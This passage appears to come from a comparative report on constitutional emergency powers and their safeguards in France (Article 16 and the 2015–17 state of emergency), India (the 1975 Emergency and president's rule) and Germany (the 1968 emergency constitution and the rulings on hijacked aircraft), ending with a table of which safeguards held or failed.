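The requirement for a Cabinet decision would have made the midnight proclamation invalid. It might not have prevented the arrests, because MISA was already in force. The opposition's leaders would already have been in jail when ministers met, and since the Cabinet approved the Emergency afterwards, it would probably have approved it beforehand too. The new rule doesn't require the Cabinet to give reasons. In 1975 the government presented its published case, *Why Emergency*, to the Lok Sabha only on 21 July, according to ThePrint.

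The narrower trigger would have made Gandhi's proclamation harder to justify. Ram said it had become necessary because political leaders were inciting the police, the armed forces and civil servants to "indiscipline and insubordination". Such incitement is not armed rebellion, but the president may act before a rebellion begins if he is satisfied that the danger is imminent. Gandhi could therefore have claimed that a mutiny was close, and someone outside the government would have had to test that claim. The amendment removed the bar on judicial review but did not say how closely judges may examine a declaration.

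The protection of Article 21 would probably have made the most difference. The majority in *ADM Jabalpur* relied on the president's order suspending enforcement of that article, and the president can no longer make such an order. At least seven high courts had been willing to hear detainees, so some people would probably have gone free, especially where officials had not completed the paperwork. Many others might have stayed in prison, because the president can still suspend Article 22, which entitles detainees to learn the grounds for their detention. Judges would also have had to decide whether to accept the secrecy rule in section 16A.

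Section 3 of the amendment, which Parliament also approved, would limit preventive detention to two months unless an advisory board found sufficient cause to extend it. A serving high court judge would chair the board, and the court's chief justice would recommend its members. The amendment let the government choose when each section would take effect, and section 3 is not among the sections listed as in force. The executive could therefore prevent a limit on its own detention power from taking effect by not setting a date.

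### Changing the rules again

Bhushan's original bill would have required a referendum, with at least 51% of the electorate taking part, on any constitutional amendment that damaged democracy, fundamental rights, free elections or the independence of the judiciary. The enacted amendment does not include this requirement. A government with the special majority needed to approve an emergency can therefore usually change the emergency clause as well, although some amendments also need the consent of half the states, and the Supreme Court can strike down any that damage the constitution's basic structure.

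Parliament loosened the 1978 rules for Punjab, which faced a violent separatist movement in the 1980s. The 59th Amendment, in 1988, allowed an emergency there on the ground of internal disturbance and let the president suspend enforcement of Article 21 during it. No government declared such an emergency, and Parliament repealed the provision less than two years later. This was the closest the 1978 rules came to a test. Parliament had removed two of the main safeguards in Punjab's case, so the restraint came from governments that chose not to use the power.

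### France's reform of Article 16

In France, most complaints about 1961 concerned how long de Gaulle kept his powers. Members of Parliament later proposed several remedies, including a 90-day limit. In 1993 an advisory committee recommended letting the Constitutional Council find that the conditions for Article 16 no longer held and set the date on which each measure would lapse. A constitutional text that the Sénat published that year described such a check as difficult to apply.

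In 2007, President Nicolas Sarkozy asked a commission under the former prime minister Édouard Balladur to propose constitutional reforms. Parliament adopted most of its proposals in July 2008 by 539 votes to 357, which was one vote more than the amendments needed, according to *Cinquante ans d'évolution constitutionnelle en France*.

After 30 days of exceptional powers, the president of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can now ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions for using them still hold. After 60 days the Council must examine the question even if nobody asks, and can do so again at any time after that. It must publish its answer as soon as possible.

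The English text in Constitute's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)* calls this answer a "decision", which suggests that the president must obey it. The French text calls it an *avis public*, an opinion given publicly, which does not bind the president. The drafters made it non-binding because they thought that judging a threat to the nation was not a purely legal task, and that a power to end the emergency would give the Council too much authority. They expected publicity to deter a president from prolonging the emergency without good reason.

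In 1961 the new rules would have allowed a referral from 23 May and required a review around 22 June. By that June date de Gaulle had issued the last of his spring and summer decisions, but he kept the powers for another 14 weeks. The opposition had enough deputies to make a referral, since 72 signed the censure motion in September. The Council would also have had clear authority to answer a referral, which it lacked when it declined to advise on that motion.

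The Council would probably have given an unfavourable opinion in June. Léon Noël, its president in 1961, wrote that the conditions had very quickly ceased to hold, because nobody could claim that the public authorities were still "interrupted". But he wrote this 15 years afterwards, and in April 1961 his Council had replaced that word with a looser standard. It could have cited the OAS attacks to justify applying that standard again.

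De Gaulle might have ignored the Council's opinion, but he would have found it harder to explain why he kept his emergency powers through the summer. Defying the Council would also be riskier today, because since 2007 Parliament has been able to remove a president for a breach of duty "manifestly incompatible" with the office, without having to prove high treason. Published findings that the emergency was no longer justified would help anyone trying to remove the president.

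The reform also left Parliament without a vote on the emergency and Article 16 without an end date. The new review covers only the conditions for using the powers, not the individual measures, so it would not have stopped de Gaulle from extending internment and the press bans until July 1962.

### The French state of emergency of 2015–17

On 13 November 2015, terrorists attacked the Bataclan theatre and other places in and around Paris and killed 130 people. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under the 1955 statute, the same *état d'urgence* that de Gaulle's government had declared in April 1961. Three days later he told Parliament that Article 16 did not fit the situation. The article's text supports him, because the president, the government and Parliament were all still working.

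The emergency lasted almost two years, until 1 November 2017. Parliament extended it six times, according to Hennette Vauchez (2018) in *The State of Emergency in France*. Many of the extension laws amended the 1955 Act, and every substantial amendment made it stricter, although Parliament could have used each vote to shorten the emergency or limit the powers.

The original Act let officials put someone under house arrest if their activities "turn out to constitute" a threat to public order and security. The amended version required only "serious reasons to believe" that their behaviour was a threat. Officials could confine people at home for up to 12 hours a day and make them report to the police three times daily. Parliament also added powers to seize electronic data, dissolve associations and close places of worship.

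Officials took about 10,000 measures under the emergency, including 4,444 house searches, 754 house arrests and 39 bans on demonstrations. Hennette Vauchez and other researchers analysed 775 court decisions on such measures and found that almost half mentioned *notes blanches*, unsigned and undated memos from the intelligence services. The largest group of people who went to court were those officials linked to radical Islam, often in vague terms. A smaller group were political activists.

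In one case, police searched a cinema in the northern town of Avesnes-sur-Helpe. The local prefect had called its manager a threat to public security, mainly because he had converted to Islam, prayed at the local mosque, had a beard and wore a djellaba. A year later, an administrative court annulled the search order because the prefect had offered nothing beyond a general context of terrorist threat. Judicial review was available, but it came too late to prevent the search.

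Another part of the 2008 reform had more practical effect than the new paragraph in Article 16. It let people involved in a court case challenge a law already in force, which nobody could do in 1961. Administrative judges used this procedure in 2016 to send several questions about the 1955 Act to the Constitutional Council. In February the Council struck down a rule that let the police copy computer data during searches, and in July Parliament restored the power with more safeguards.

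Hollande also wanted to put the state of emergency into the constitution. The National Assembly approved an amendment in February 2016, but the Senate passed a different version in March. A constitutional amendment needs both chambers to adopt the same text, so Hollande abandoned it. The chambers disagreed mainly over another proposal in the bill, to strip convicted terrorists of French nationality.

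Pasquino, in *Constitutionalizing Emergency Power in a Time of Jihadist Terrorism*, considers this a missed opportunity. He draws on the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who argued in 1978 that governments will act in a crisis whether or not the constitution provides for one, and that without such provisions they will ignore legal limits that seem unsuited to the emergency. Böckenförde therefore wanted the constitution to define and limit emergency powers, and to have one body declare the emergency and another use the powers.

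The French experience supports only part of this argument. The government did not act outside the law, since it acted under a statute, sought Parliament's votes and answered to the courts. Hennette Vauchez is more worried by how easily the government could change the law. A constitutional text might have prevented Parliament from adding new powers by ordinary majority, but only if the text itself had listed the permitted measures.

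Two days before the emergency ended, a new security law made its main powers permanent. Hennette Vauchez sees this as an example of emergency powers becoming normal law. She notes that Olivier Le Bot, another French scholar, gives more weight to the differences between the new law and the 1955 Act. Even if those differences are substantial, French law did not return to what it had been before the emergency began in November 2015.

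### President's rule in the Indian states

India has declared no national emergency since 1977. But Article 356 lets the president, on the central government's advice, take over a state that can no longer be governed according to the constitution. Indians call this "president's rule". Parliament has two months to approve it, and a simple majority is enough.

Governments relied on this power long before the 44th Amendment. On 22 July 1975, just after the Rajya Sabha approved the Emergency, the home minister asked it to extend president's rule in Nagaland for another six months. He said that members of the state assembly kept changing sides, reportedly for money or ministerial posts, and that the governor thought no stable government was possible (Rajya Sabha, *Resolution seeking approval of Proclamation of Emergency*, 1975).

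The Janata government also used the power, removing nine state governments run by Congress in 1977. It argued that Congress had lost the voters' confidence in the general election. Gandhi did the same to nine states after she returned to office in 1980. In both years the central government was removing its opponents, and disorder was at most a minor reason.

The 44th Amendment limited how long president's rule could last. Each approval now covered six months, and Parliament could extend president's rule beyond a year only if a national emergency was in force in at least part of the state and the Election Commission certified that state elections were difficult to hold. Parliament found this too strict for Punjab and amended the constitution several times to make exceptions, eventually allowing president's rule there for up to five years.

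The amendment also removed a clause that barred courts from reviewing the president's decision to take over a state. This helped make possible *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994), in which nine Supreme Court judges considered several takeovers. Bommai had been chief minister of Karnataka until 1989, when the central government dismissed him after some of his supporters appeared to defect. The governor had refused his offer to prove his majority in the assembly.

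The court held that judges could ask whether the government had relevant material to justify a takeover and whether it had acted in bad faith. It also held that a vote in the assembly, not a governor's opinion, should normally decide whether a chief minister had a majority. The president could suspend an assembly but not dissolve it until both Houses of Parliament had approved the takeover. If the takeover was unlawful, the court could restore the dismissed government.

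The judges found that the takeovers in Karnataka, Meghalaya and Nagaland were unlawful. They upheld three others, which the central government carried out after a Hindu crowd destroyed a mosque at Ayodhya in 1992. The ruling came too late for Bommai, because Karnataka had elected a new assembly more than four years earlier.

Later courts acted faster. In 2016 the Uttarakhand High Court set aside a takeover of the state government within weeks. The Supreme Court then ordered a vote in the assembly, and the dismissed chief minister won it and returned to office. President's rule also became less common after the 1994 ruling, but the ruling may not be the only reason. For much of that period, coalitions governed India with the support of regional parties, which had their own reasons to oppose such takeovers.

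### Do stricter clauses push governments towards other laws?

The dates don't support the idea that stricter clauses caused governments to use other laws, because both countries were already using them before the reforms. France had used the 1955 Act five times before 2015, most recently during urban riots in 2005, three years before it amended Article 16. In 2015 the obstacle to using Article 16 was the original 1958 requirement that the public authorities' functioning be interrupted, which the reform had left unchanged. India's governments had used president's rule and preventive detention for decades before the 1978 reform.

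President's rule is also a poor substitute for a national emergency. It lets the central government run a state, but it does not suspend fundamental rights or allow Parliament to postpone a general election, so Gandhi could not have used it to do what she did in 1975.

Reforming one clause does little to limit a government that can get similar powers in other ways. India tightened Article 352 in 1979, but in 1980 Parliament passed the National Security Act, which again allowed preventive detention for up to a year without a declaration of emergency. In France, the Constitutional Council's new power to review the length of an emergency applied only to Article 16, so it did not cover the two-year emergency that began in 2015.

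Defenders of the reforms can reply that the clauses have succeeded because nobody has used them, since their purpose was to make the most dangerous powers hard to invoke. India has since faced insurgencies, the assassination of a prime minister and, in 1999, an armed conflict with Pakistan in Kargil, all without declaring a national emergency. During the Kargil conflict, the government could have cited external aggression, which was still a valid ground for declaring one.

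This reply is partly persuasive, but the effect of the new rules is hard to separate from the memory of 1977, when voters removed the only prime minister who had declared an emergency against domestic opponents. Many governments since 1989 have also lacked the two-thirds majority needed to approve an emergency. By this report's standard, most of the new safeguards in India's Article 352 and France's Article 16 therefore remain untested.

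The alternatives to constitutional emergency clauses are not always worse for the people affected. Someone whose home the French police searched in 2015 could challenge both the order and the statute behind it, unlike someone affected by de Gaulle's most serious decisions in 1961. But most of de Gaulle's measures ended within 15 months, while the main powers officials used in 2015 are now part of ordinary French law.

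## What does Germany's unused emergency constitution of 1968 show?

Germany's emergency constitution is a set of amendments to the Basic Law, the 1949 constitution, that the West German parliament passed in 1968. Its core, Articles 115a to 115l, sets out the rules for a state of defence. Parliament has never declared one, so these rules have never been used in a crisis. But German judges have ruled on the related provisions about using troops inside the country, and in 1977 the government had to handle a terrorist kidnapping that the emergency constitution did not cover.

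### Why West Germany wrote it

West Germany's 1949 constitution left out a general emergency clause because of Weimar's Article 48. But the United States, Britain and France, which had occupied the country after the war, kept emergency powers over it. Under a 1949 statute, they could take back full authority if they thought this essential for security or for preserving democracy.

A revised treaty dropped that general power in 1955, but the Allies kept the right to protect their own troops in West Germany until German authorities had similar powers under German law. As Starski notes, the treaty required those powers to include the ability to deal with a serious disturbance of public order. West Germany therefore had to create its own emergency powers to end the Allies' emergency rights.

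The Allied rights were open to misuse, and no German institution controlled them. In *Die Notstandsverfassung von 1968* (2021), a history of the amendment, the Bonn law professor Hillgruber describes a scandal that came to light in 1963. West Germany's domestic intelligence service had no legal power to open letters or tap telephones. Since 1956 it had been asking the Allies to do so under their reserved rights and pass on the results, even in cases unrelated to the security of Allied troops.

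### From the first draft to the vote

Interior minister Gerhard Schröder, no relation to the later chancellor, proposed the first draft in 1960. He called an emergency the "hour of the executive", and his draft would have let the government issue decrees with the force of law once the Bundestag, the elected parliament, had declared one. The government could also have restricted free expression, assembly, association, movement and the choice of occupation more than the Basic Law normally allowed.

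Schröder's draft had better checks than Article 48, since the government answered to the Bundestag and the Constitutional Court could review both the declaration and the decrees. But the draft covered just as wide a range of situations. All the parliamentary groups rejected it, mainly because it bypassed parliament even when parliament could still function.

Each later draft gave less power to the government:

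- In 1962 the next interior minister, Hermann Höcherl, separated external, internal and natural emergencies. He proposed a 30-member emergency parliament and kept government decrees only for situations that needed immediate action.
- By 1965 the Bundestag's legal committee had spent 38 meetings and more than 150 hours on that draft. It strengthened the emergency parliament, now called the Joint Committee, and reduced the limits on rights. The Social Democrats, whose votes a constitutional amendment needed, did not support it so close to an election.
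- In 1967 a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats dropped government decrees altogether. It accepted the Social Democrats' demand for a two-thirds vote to declare an external emergency, and it left the freedoms of speech, assembly and association as they were in normal times.

Opposition outside parliament grew even as the drafts became milder. Trade unions feared that the government would use emergency powers to break strikes. Students and left-wing academics compared the proposal to Hitler's Enabling Act. The jurist Jürgen Seifert called the emergency laws enabling acts with a time fuse, because they granted powers for use at an unspecified later date. The philosopher Karl Jaspers warned that someone could use them at a fateful moment to set up a dictatorship in a single act.

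The government gave its critics more reason for suspicion. The interior ministry had secretly drafted emergency decrees, expecting parliament to grant it the power to issue them. East Germany published some of them in May 1966, and even then the West German government refused to release the rest.

Supporters argued that emergencies happen whether or not a constitution provides for them, and that written powers have limits that improvised ones lack. Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, also argued from sovereignty, telling the Bundestag that the Allied rights had made West Germans look like subtenants in their own house.

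The Bundestag adopted the amendment on 30 May 1968 by 384 votes to 100. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, approved it unanimously in June, and the Allied emergency rights lapsed when the amendment came into force. It also gave Germans a right to resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order if no other remedy is available.

Hillgruber calls the protesters' contribution purely destructive and credits parliament with the improvements. He has a good case that parliament did the work, since the Social Democrats blocked the early drafts and the legal committee rewrote them. The jurist Ulrich K. Preuß, who took part in the protests as a student, now considers the laws fairly harmless and thinks public resistance helped make them so. The record supports Preuß at least on strikes, because Hillgruber also reports that parliament added a ban on using emergency measures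 against industrial disputes to reassure the unions.

### How a state of defence begins

The English text of the Basic Law on Legislationline sets out three ways in which a state of defence can begin.

In the normal procedure, the federal government asks the Bundestag to find that an armed attack on German territory is under way or imminent. The finding requires two-thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all Bundestag members, and the consent of the Bundesrat. The government can't declare the emergency itself, and unrest at home does not count as an armed attack.

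If the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, the Joint Committee decides instead whether to declare a state of defence. The Bundestag supplies 32 of the committee's 48 members in proportion to party strength, and none of the 32 may belong to the government. The other 16 come from the Bundesrat, one for each state, and are not bound by their state governments' instructions. A declaration needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all committee members, so as few as 25 people could make one.

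The third rule covers an attack so sudden that no federal body can decide anything. The law then treats the state of defence as declared from the moment the attack began, and the federal president announces that time as soon as possible. This rule applies only to an actual attack, so a government could not invoke it against a threat that only the government perceived. But no vote has to follow, and the emergency continues until parliament ends it.

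### What changes, and what stays in force

Once a state of defence is in force, command of the armed forces passes from the defence minister to the chancellor. The federal parliament can legislate on matters that normally belong to the states, and the federal government can give orders to state governments. The two chambers debate urgent government bills together. Starski thinks this last rule mainly lets the government insist on speed, and doubts that it adds much, because parliament can already pass ordinary bills very quickly.

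The articles on the state of defence allow only two new departures from basic rights. Parliament can make temporary rules on compensation for expropriated property. It can also extend the time police may hold someone without a judge's decision, from the end of the day after the arrest to a maximum of four days, but only where no judge could act sooner. Separate rules allow the state to assign people to certain jobs. Nothing permits a government to imprison its opponents for months without a hearing, as Gandhi's government did.

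Other parts of the Basic Law also stay in force. The police need the Bundestag's permission to arrest one of its members, unless they catch the member during the offence or by the end of the next day, and the Bundestag can demand the release of any member in custody. In India in 1975, by contrast, the government jailed members of Parliament before the vote on the Emergency. The Basic Law also bans extraordinary courts. It lets parliament create military criminal courts that can sit during a state of defence, but the ordinary Federal Court of Justice reviews their judgments.

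If the Bundestag cannot meet, the Joint Committee takes over the powers of both chambers. The committee itself decides, by a two-thirds vote, whether the Bundestag is unable to meet, which is a weakness in a body meant only as a substitute. But it may not amend, repeal or suspend any part of the Basic Law. Its laws lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends, and the Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can repeal them at any time. The committee can replace the chancellor only by electing a successor with the votes of two-thirds of its members, whereas the Bundestag needs only a majority.

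Nobody may impair the status or work of the Constitutional Court. The Joint Committee can change the law governing the court only if the court agrees that the change is necessary for it to keep working. Judges serve a single twelve-year term, so a government cannot offer them another. In India, the government could make a judge chief justice or pass over one who had ruled against it.

Nobody can dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence. If its term would expire during the emergency, it is extended until six months after the emergency ends. The same applies to state parliaments and Constitutional Court judges, and the president's term is extended until nine months after it ends.

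This extension is automatic, and it gives a government that fears an election a reason to prolong the emergency. The state of defence has no time limit. Parliament can end it at any time and must do so without delay once the conditions no longer exist, but it continues without a renewal vote. Because a declaration requires a two-thirds majority, an opposition with just over a third of the votes can prevent one, but it could not end a state of defence if the government kept its ordinary majority in the Bundestag. The Bundesrat could only force the Bundestag to vote on ending it. The opposition might ask the Constitutional Court to enforce the duty to end it, but the articles do not specify how closely judges could examine the military situation.

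The German drafters were more careful about how an emergency starts than about how it ends. India's reformed clause is stricter about the ending because it sets a six-month limit.

### Lesser emergencies

The 1968 amendment also covers situations short of an armed attack. They have different triggers and give the executive different powers.

| Regime | Trigger | Who can start it | Who can stop it |
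|---|---|---|---|
| State of defence | Armed attack, actual or imminent | The Bundestag by two-thirds, with the Bundesrat's consent | The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent |
| State of tension | Not defined | The Bundestag, by two-thirds of the votes cast | The Bundestag can cancel any measure |
| Internal emergency | Imminent danger to the existence or free democratic order of the country or a state | The affected state or the federal government | The Bundesrat for federal control of the police; either chamber for troops |
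| Disaster | Natural disaster or particularly grave accident | The affected state, or the federal government if several states are in danger | The Bundesrat, for federal measures |

Most jurists understand the state of tension as a stage in which an armed attack on Germany has become likely, before the state of defence. It activates laws that parliament has already passed for such a time. One of these lets the government regulate almost any part of the economy if the market fails to supply what the country needs.

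The two-thirds vote required to declare a state of tension is a limited safeguard, because emergency laws can be used without that declaration. The Bundestag can instead approve the use of a particular law, and for most laws an ordinary majority is enough. The government can also apply emergency laws without a Bundestag vote if an international body authorizes this under an alliance treaty and the government agrees. The Bundestag can then cancel the measures only by a majority of all its members.

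In autumn 2025, after drone sightings over Germany, the Christian Democrat politician Roderich Kiesewetter called for a state of tension, partly to give the armed forces clearer powers against drones. The Bundestag did not declare one that autumn. A declaration would also have revived compulsory military service, which Germany suspended in 2011.

In an internal emergency, the federal government can take command of the states' police. If the police are not enough, it can send soldiers to help them protect civilian property and fight organised armed insurgents. It needs no vote to begin, but it gains no power to make law, and the only basic right it can restrict further is freedom of movement. A German government facing a revolt like the one in Algiers could use troops against the generals, but it could not legislate by decree for five months as de Gaulle did.

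### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

The most important court rulings have been about the rules on disasters, whose drafters were thinking of events like the 1962 floods in northern Germany. In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft and circled over Frankfurt's banking district, threatening to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed after the authorities met his demands. Two years later parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, which let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft about to be used to kill people.

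Six frequent flyers challenged this power. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the case before anyone had used the power, because it would have been unreasonable to make the complainants wait until they were victims. The court declared the power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

The main ground was human dignity, which the Basic Law makes inviolable. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft cannot escape or influence what happens to them. If the state kills them to save people on the ground, it treats them as mere objects of a rescue operation for others. The court rejected several arguments on the other side:

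- Passengers do not consent to this risk by boarding. The court called that idea an unrealistic fiction.
- It makes no difference that they may be about to die anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it remains.
- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but may use only means that the constitution allows.
- Some argue that citizens must sacrifice themselves if the survival of the state depends on it. The court did not decide whether such a duty exists, because the Act dealt with crimes and accidents, not with attacks meant to destroy the state.

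The judges also doubted that a minister would know enough to decide. A pilots' association told them that fighter crews can learn little by flying near a suspicious aircraft, and that the hijackers' intentions usually remain guesswork until the end. The order to fire might therefore come too early.

Uncertainty makes the ruling easier to accept, but the court's principle does not depend on it. Even if the government knew that an aircraft with 100 passengers was about to hit a stadium holding thousands, no statute could authorise it to fire. The evidence about fighter crews therefore does not answer critics who think the state should save the larger number. But the court said that dignity would not prevent the state from shooting down an aircraft that carried only attackers. It also limited its reasoning to situations other than war, so the ruling does not settle what the government may do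 in a state of defence.

The second ground was that, when a disaster affects several states, Article 35 gives the decision to send troops to the federal government, meaning the chancellor and all the ministers together. The Act let the defence minister decide alone if the others could not act in time, and its drafters expected that this would usually happen.

Bavaria and Hesse challenged other parts of the Act, and the court's two panels disagreed about what the military could do. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) settled the dispute with a joint decision of both panels. It reversed the 2006 judgment on one point and allowed military weapons in a disaster, but only as a last resort and once a catastrophe is already under way. A threat from a crowd of demonstrators could never qualify. The judges wanted to stop governments from using the disaster rules to get around the stricter rules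 on insurgents.

The court did not relax the rule on who decides. Only the full Cabinet can send troops in such a disaster, even when time is short. The Cabinet cannot delegate the decision to one minister, and parliament cannot pass a law allowing it to. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013) reports the final ruling, which struck down the defence minister's power to decide alone. The judges kept the powers to divert an aircraft, force it to land or fire warning shots.

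In India in 1975, a rule of business let the prime minister bypass the Cabinet on the night when its consent mattered most. The German rulings prevent this for troop deployments of this kind, but they can also block a leader who is acting in good faith. A hijacked aircraft may reach its target before the Cabinet can meet, and the 2006 judgment acknowledged that there would generally be no time to follow the constitutional procedure. The judges treated this as a reason to reject the power rather than relax the procedure.

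These rulings are good evidence that German judges will limit emergency powers. But the judges reviewed the law in calm conditions, when no aircraft posed an immediate threat. They had a year to decide the first case, and the final ruling came eight years after the Act. The Indian Supreme Court faced a much harder test because it had to rule while the government was holding the prisoners.

### The kidnapping of 1977 and Böckenförde's warning

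In its 2006 judgment, the court did not decide whether a minister who ordered a shoot-down anyway would be guilty of a crime. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order if necessary and would rely on an emergency right above the written law. Thirty years earlier, a West German government had relied on necessity in a real crisis.

On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation, and demanded the release of its imprisoned members. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt consulted a crisis staff that included opposition leaders, a body the constitution did not provide for. The authorities cut the prisoners off from each other and from their lawyers, although no statute clearly allowed this. They justified it by the criminal-law principle that necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful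 act. Parliament passed a law permitting such isolation at the end of September, within days of receiving the bill.

Schleyer's family asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the government to meet the kidnappers' demands. The court refused on 16 October, holding that the government could choose how to protect life, a principle it cited again in 2006. On 18 October, commandos freed the hostages on a Lufthansa plane that allies of the group had hijacked. The kidnappers then murdered Schleyer.

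The government never used the emergency constitution. The kidnapping was not an armed attack on German territory, and the rules on internal emergencies would only have let the government move police and troops. It needed a legal basis for isolating prisoners, which no emergency article provided.

The following year Böckenförde argued that unless the constitution provides for a crisis, officials will ignore legal limits that are unsuitable for one. He objected to treating necessity as a source of state power. The principle was meant for individuals facing sudden danger, and it does not specify who may act, for how long or under whose control. If officials can rely on it whenever the written law seems inadequate, they have an emergency power with no defined limits.

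Hillgruber, citing Böckenförde, similarly argues that leaving emergencies out of the constitution creates only an appearance of legal certainty. In his view, when an emergency comes, an unwritten emergency law takes over and gives the government unlimited powers.

The constitutional scholar Klaus Stern concluded instead that the executive must have some power beyond the written constitution to preserve it, because no drafter could foresee every crisis. Starski reports that neither courts nor scholars have accepted this. If the government could always fall back on unwritten powers, the limits that parliament debated for eight years would barely constrain it.

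The events of 1977 support Böckenförde's account of how officials behave. Officials acted first and found a legal justification afterwards, and Jung's statement in 2007 suggests that others would do the same. But the events give less support to his remedy. West Germany already had one of the most detailed emergency constitutions in the world, and it did not cover the crisis. A more general clause would have covered it, but drafters had spent the 1960s removing that kind of clause. The isolation of the prisoners had a weak legal basis for about four weeks, until an ordinary statute solved the problem.

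### Why has nobody used it?

The simplest explanation for why Germany has never declared a state of defence is that no one has attacked it. The trigger is narrow, and no government since 1968 could plausibly have claimed that it was met. That is enough to explain why the emergency provisions have not been used, so we can learn little from their non-use about whether the safeguards would work in a war.

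Another explanation is the emergency constitution's design. With a vaguer trigger, a government might have declared an emergency over the terrorism of the 1970s. Most governments since 1969 would also have needed opposition votes to reach two-thirds of the Bundestag. Both points are reasonable, but the effect of the design can't be separated from that of the political conditions of the time. Schmidt worked closely with the opposition in 1977 and quickly got his law through parliament. There is no sign that he wanted to declare a state of defence but was deterred by the strict rules.

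In 1968 the jurist Konrad Hesse, cited by Starski, objected that the emergency rules were so complex and narrow that a government could hardly apply them in a crisis. If he was right, the fact that they have never been used could be a sign of failure, because officials would turn to other laws or to no law at all.

Hesse's objection is weakest for a sudden invasion, since the state of defence would then begin without a vote. It is stronger for threats that develop slowly or don't clearly amount to an armed attack, such as sabotage or drone flights, because two-thirds of the Bundestag would have to agree on what was happening, perhaps on the basis of secret intelligence. It is strongest for a hijacked aircraft, where the court accepted that the required procedure would usually take too long. But complexity can explain why the rules have gone unused only if a government wanted to use them and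 found that it could not, and there is no known case of this for the state of defence.

Protesters in 1968 carried placards claiming that emergency laws would bring about an emergency. In more than half a century they have not, which counts against that prediction. Jaspers warned instead that the laws would be dangerous at a fateful moment in the wrong hands. Germany has not faced such a moment since, so his claim remains untested.

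## Which safeguards held, which failed, and why?

The table below gives verdicts on ten safeguards in each of the three countries. Governments tested the safeguard in only 11 of the 30 cases. Three held, seven failed, and India's government removed one. In another 11 cases the safeguard was absent, and in the other eight it remains untested.

| Safeguard | France 1961 | India 1975–77 | Germany since 1968 |
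|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger wording | Failed: did not end the powers once the revolt was over | Failed: "internal disturbance" could cover protests | Untested: no government has claimed an armed attack |
| Prior consultation | Untested: the Constitutional Council agreed | Failed: the prime minister bypassed the Cabinet | Absent: a vote takes its place |
| Legislative confirmation | Absent: Parliament had no vote | Failed: both Houses approved easily | Untested: nobody has asked for the two-thirds vote |
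| Time limit | Absent: the president chose the end date | Absent: none once Parliament had approved | Absent: a state of defence has no end date |
| Review of the declaration | Absent: an act of government | Removed: the 38th Amendment barred it | Untested: no declaration to review |
| Review of individual measures | Failed: the Conseil d'État would not examine the most serious ones | Failed: the Supreme Court turned detainees away | Held: judges struck down the power to shoot down aircraft, though in calm conditions |
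| Non-suspendable rights | Absent: Article 16 listed none | Absent: the president could suspend enforcement of any fundamental right | Untested: the 2006 ruling on dignity did not cover war |
| Protected legislature | Held, weakly: Parliament's right to meet probably hastened the end | Absent: nothing stopped the government from jailing members | Untested: the bar on dissolution has never applied |
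| Elections | Untested: no general election was due | Held, a year late: voters removed the government | Absent: elections wait until after a state of defence |
| Later inquiry | Absent: Article 16 provided for none | Failed: no trials followed in the special courts | Untested: no state of defence to investigate |

All three safeguards that held need a qualification. The German judges ruled on a statute that nobody had yet used, and Indian voters had to wait until Gandhi called an election. In France, the main evidence that the safeguard worked is the timing of de Gaulle's decision.

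Some of the other verdicts are debatable. French courts could review minor emergency measures but not the most serious ones, so one could call that safeguard absent rather than failed. Prior consultation in France may have worked better than its verdict in the table. Chevallier wonders whether the Constitutional Council's advice on each measure helped keep de Gaulle's decisions narrow, but he could not check because the advice was secret.

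The trigger for France's Article 16 was probably always weaker than it looked. According to Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), a justice ministry working group commenting on the draft constitution suggested that the article might apply to a general strike that endangered the life of the nation. Ackerman also points out that the article let Parliament sit throughout the emergency, which makes sense only if the drafters expected a partial breakdown. This gives some support to the Council's loose reading of "interrupted" in April 1961.

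### Was the checker independent of the declarer?

In the Roman Republic, the consuls appointed a dictator on the Senate's advice, and he ruled for up to six months. *The Law of Exception* (2004), a typology of emergency powers by John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, stresses that the dictator did not decide whether there was an emergency. People who will not hold emergency powers themselves have less reason to exaggerate a crisis.

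France did not separate the power to declare an emergency from the power to act under it in 1961, since de Gaulle declared the emergency, used the powers and decided when to give them up. In India the separation was only formal, because the president signed what the prime minister recommended. In Germany, the Bundestag declares a state of defence and the government then uses the emergency powers. But a chancellor normally has majority support in the Bundestag, so a simple majority vote would add little independence. Because the declaration requires two-thirds, the government needs opposition votes unless the governing parties already have that many seats.

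India's record fits this explanation well. The Congress majority approved the Emergency, extended its own term and passed the amendments. The government also controlled who became chief justice. In *Executives in Crisis*, a study of emergency powers in four countries, Johnson (2020) concludes that India's legislature and executive worked "in tandem". He thinks the government had by then turned the Supreme Court into a near "rubber stamp".

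In November 1975 the court had struck down the clause protecting Gandhi's election, so that description is too strong. Judges' dependence on the government made them less likely to resist it, but didn't determine every ruling.

The French case shows that a reviewing body's independence is not enough to check emergency powers. The president appointed only a third of the Constitutional Council's members, and Chevallier points out that members could not be reappointed. But the Council could only advise de Gaulle, and it had no authority to decide when the emergency should end.

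### Did silence end the emergency or prolong it?

The time limit is the only safeguard that fared the same in all three countries. None of the constitutions fixed an end date for an emergency once it was properly under way, so it would continue unless someone acted to end it. If nobody has to vote on an emergency, a government can keep it going without defending it.

India's earlier emergencies show the effect more clearly than the 1975 one. According to Johnson, the government declared an emergency in 1962 over a short war with China, and it was still in force when fighting with Pakistan began in August 1965. That fighting receded within weeks, but the emergency lasted until January 1968. The government declared another in December 1971, which was still in force when Gandhi declared hers. India was therefore under an emergency for all but about four years between late 1962 and early 1977,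 although the wars took up only a few months.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in France, where de Gaulle kept his emergency powers through the summer but hardly used them. A vote might have stopped him, since Chevallier thought the Assembly would probably have passed a censure motion that September. But many deputies were angry about farm prices, and they might still have voted to keep the powers for use against the OAS.

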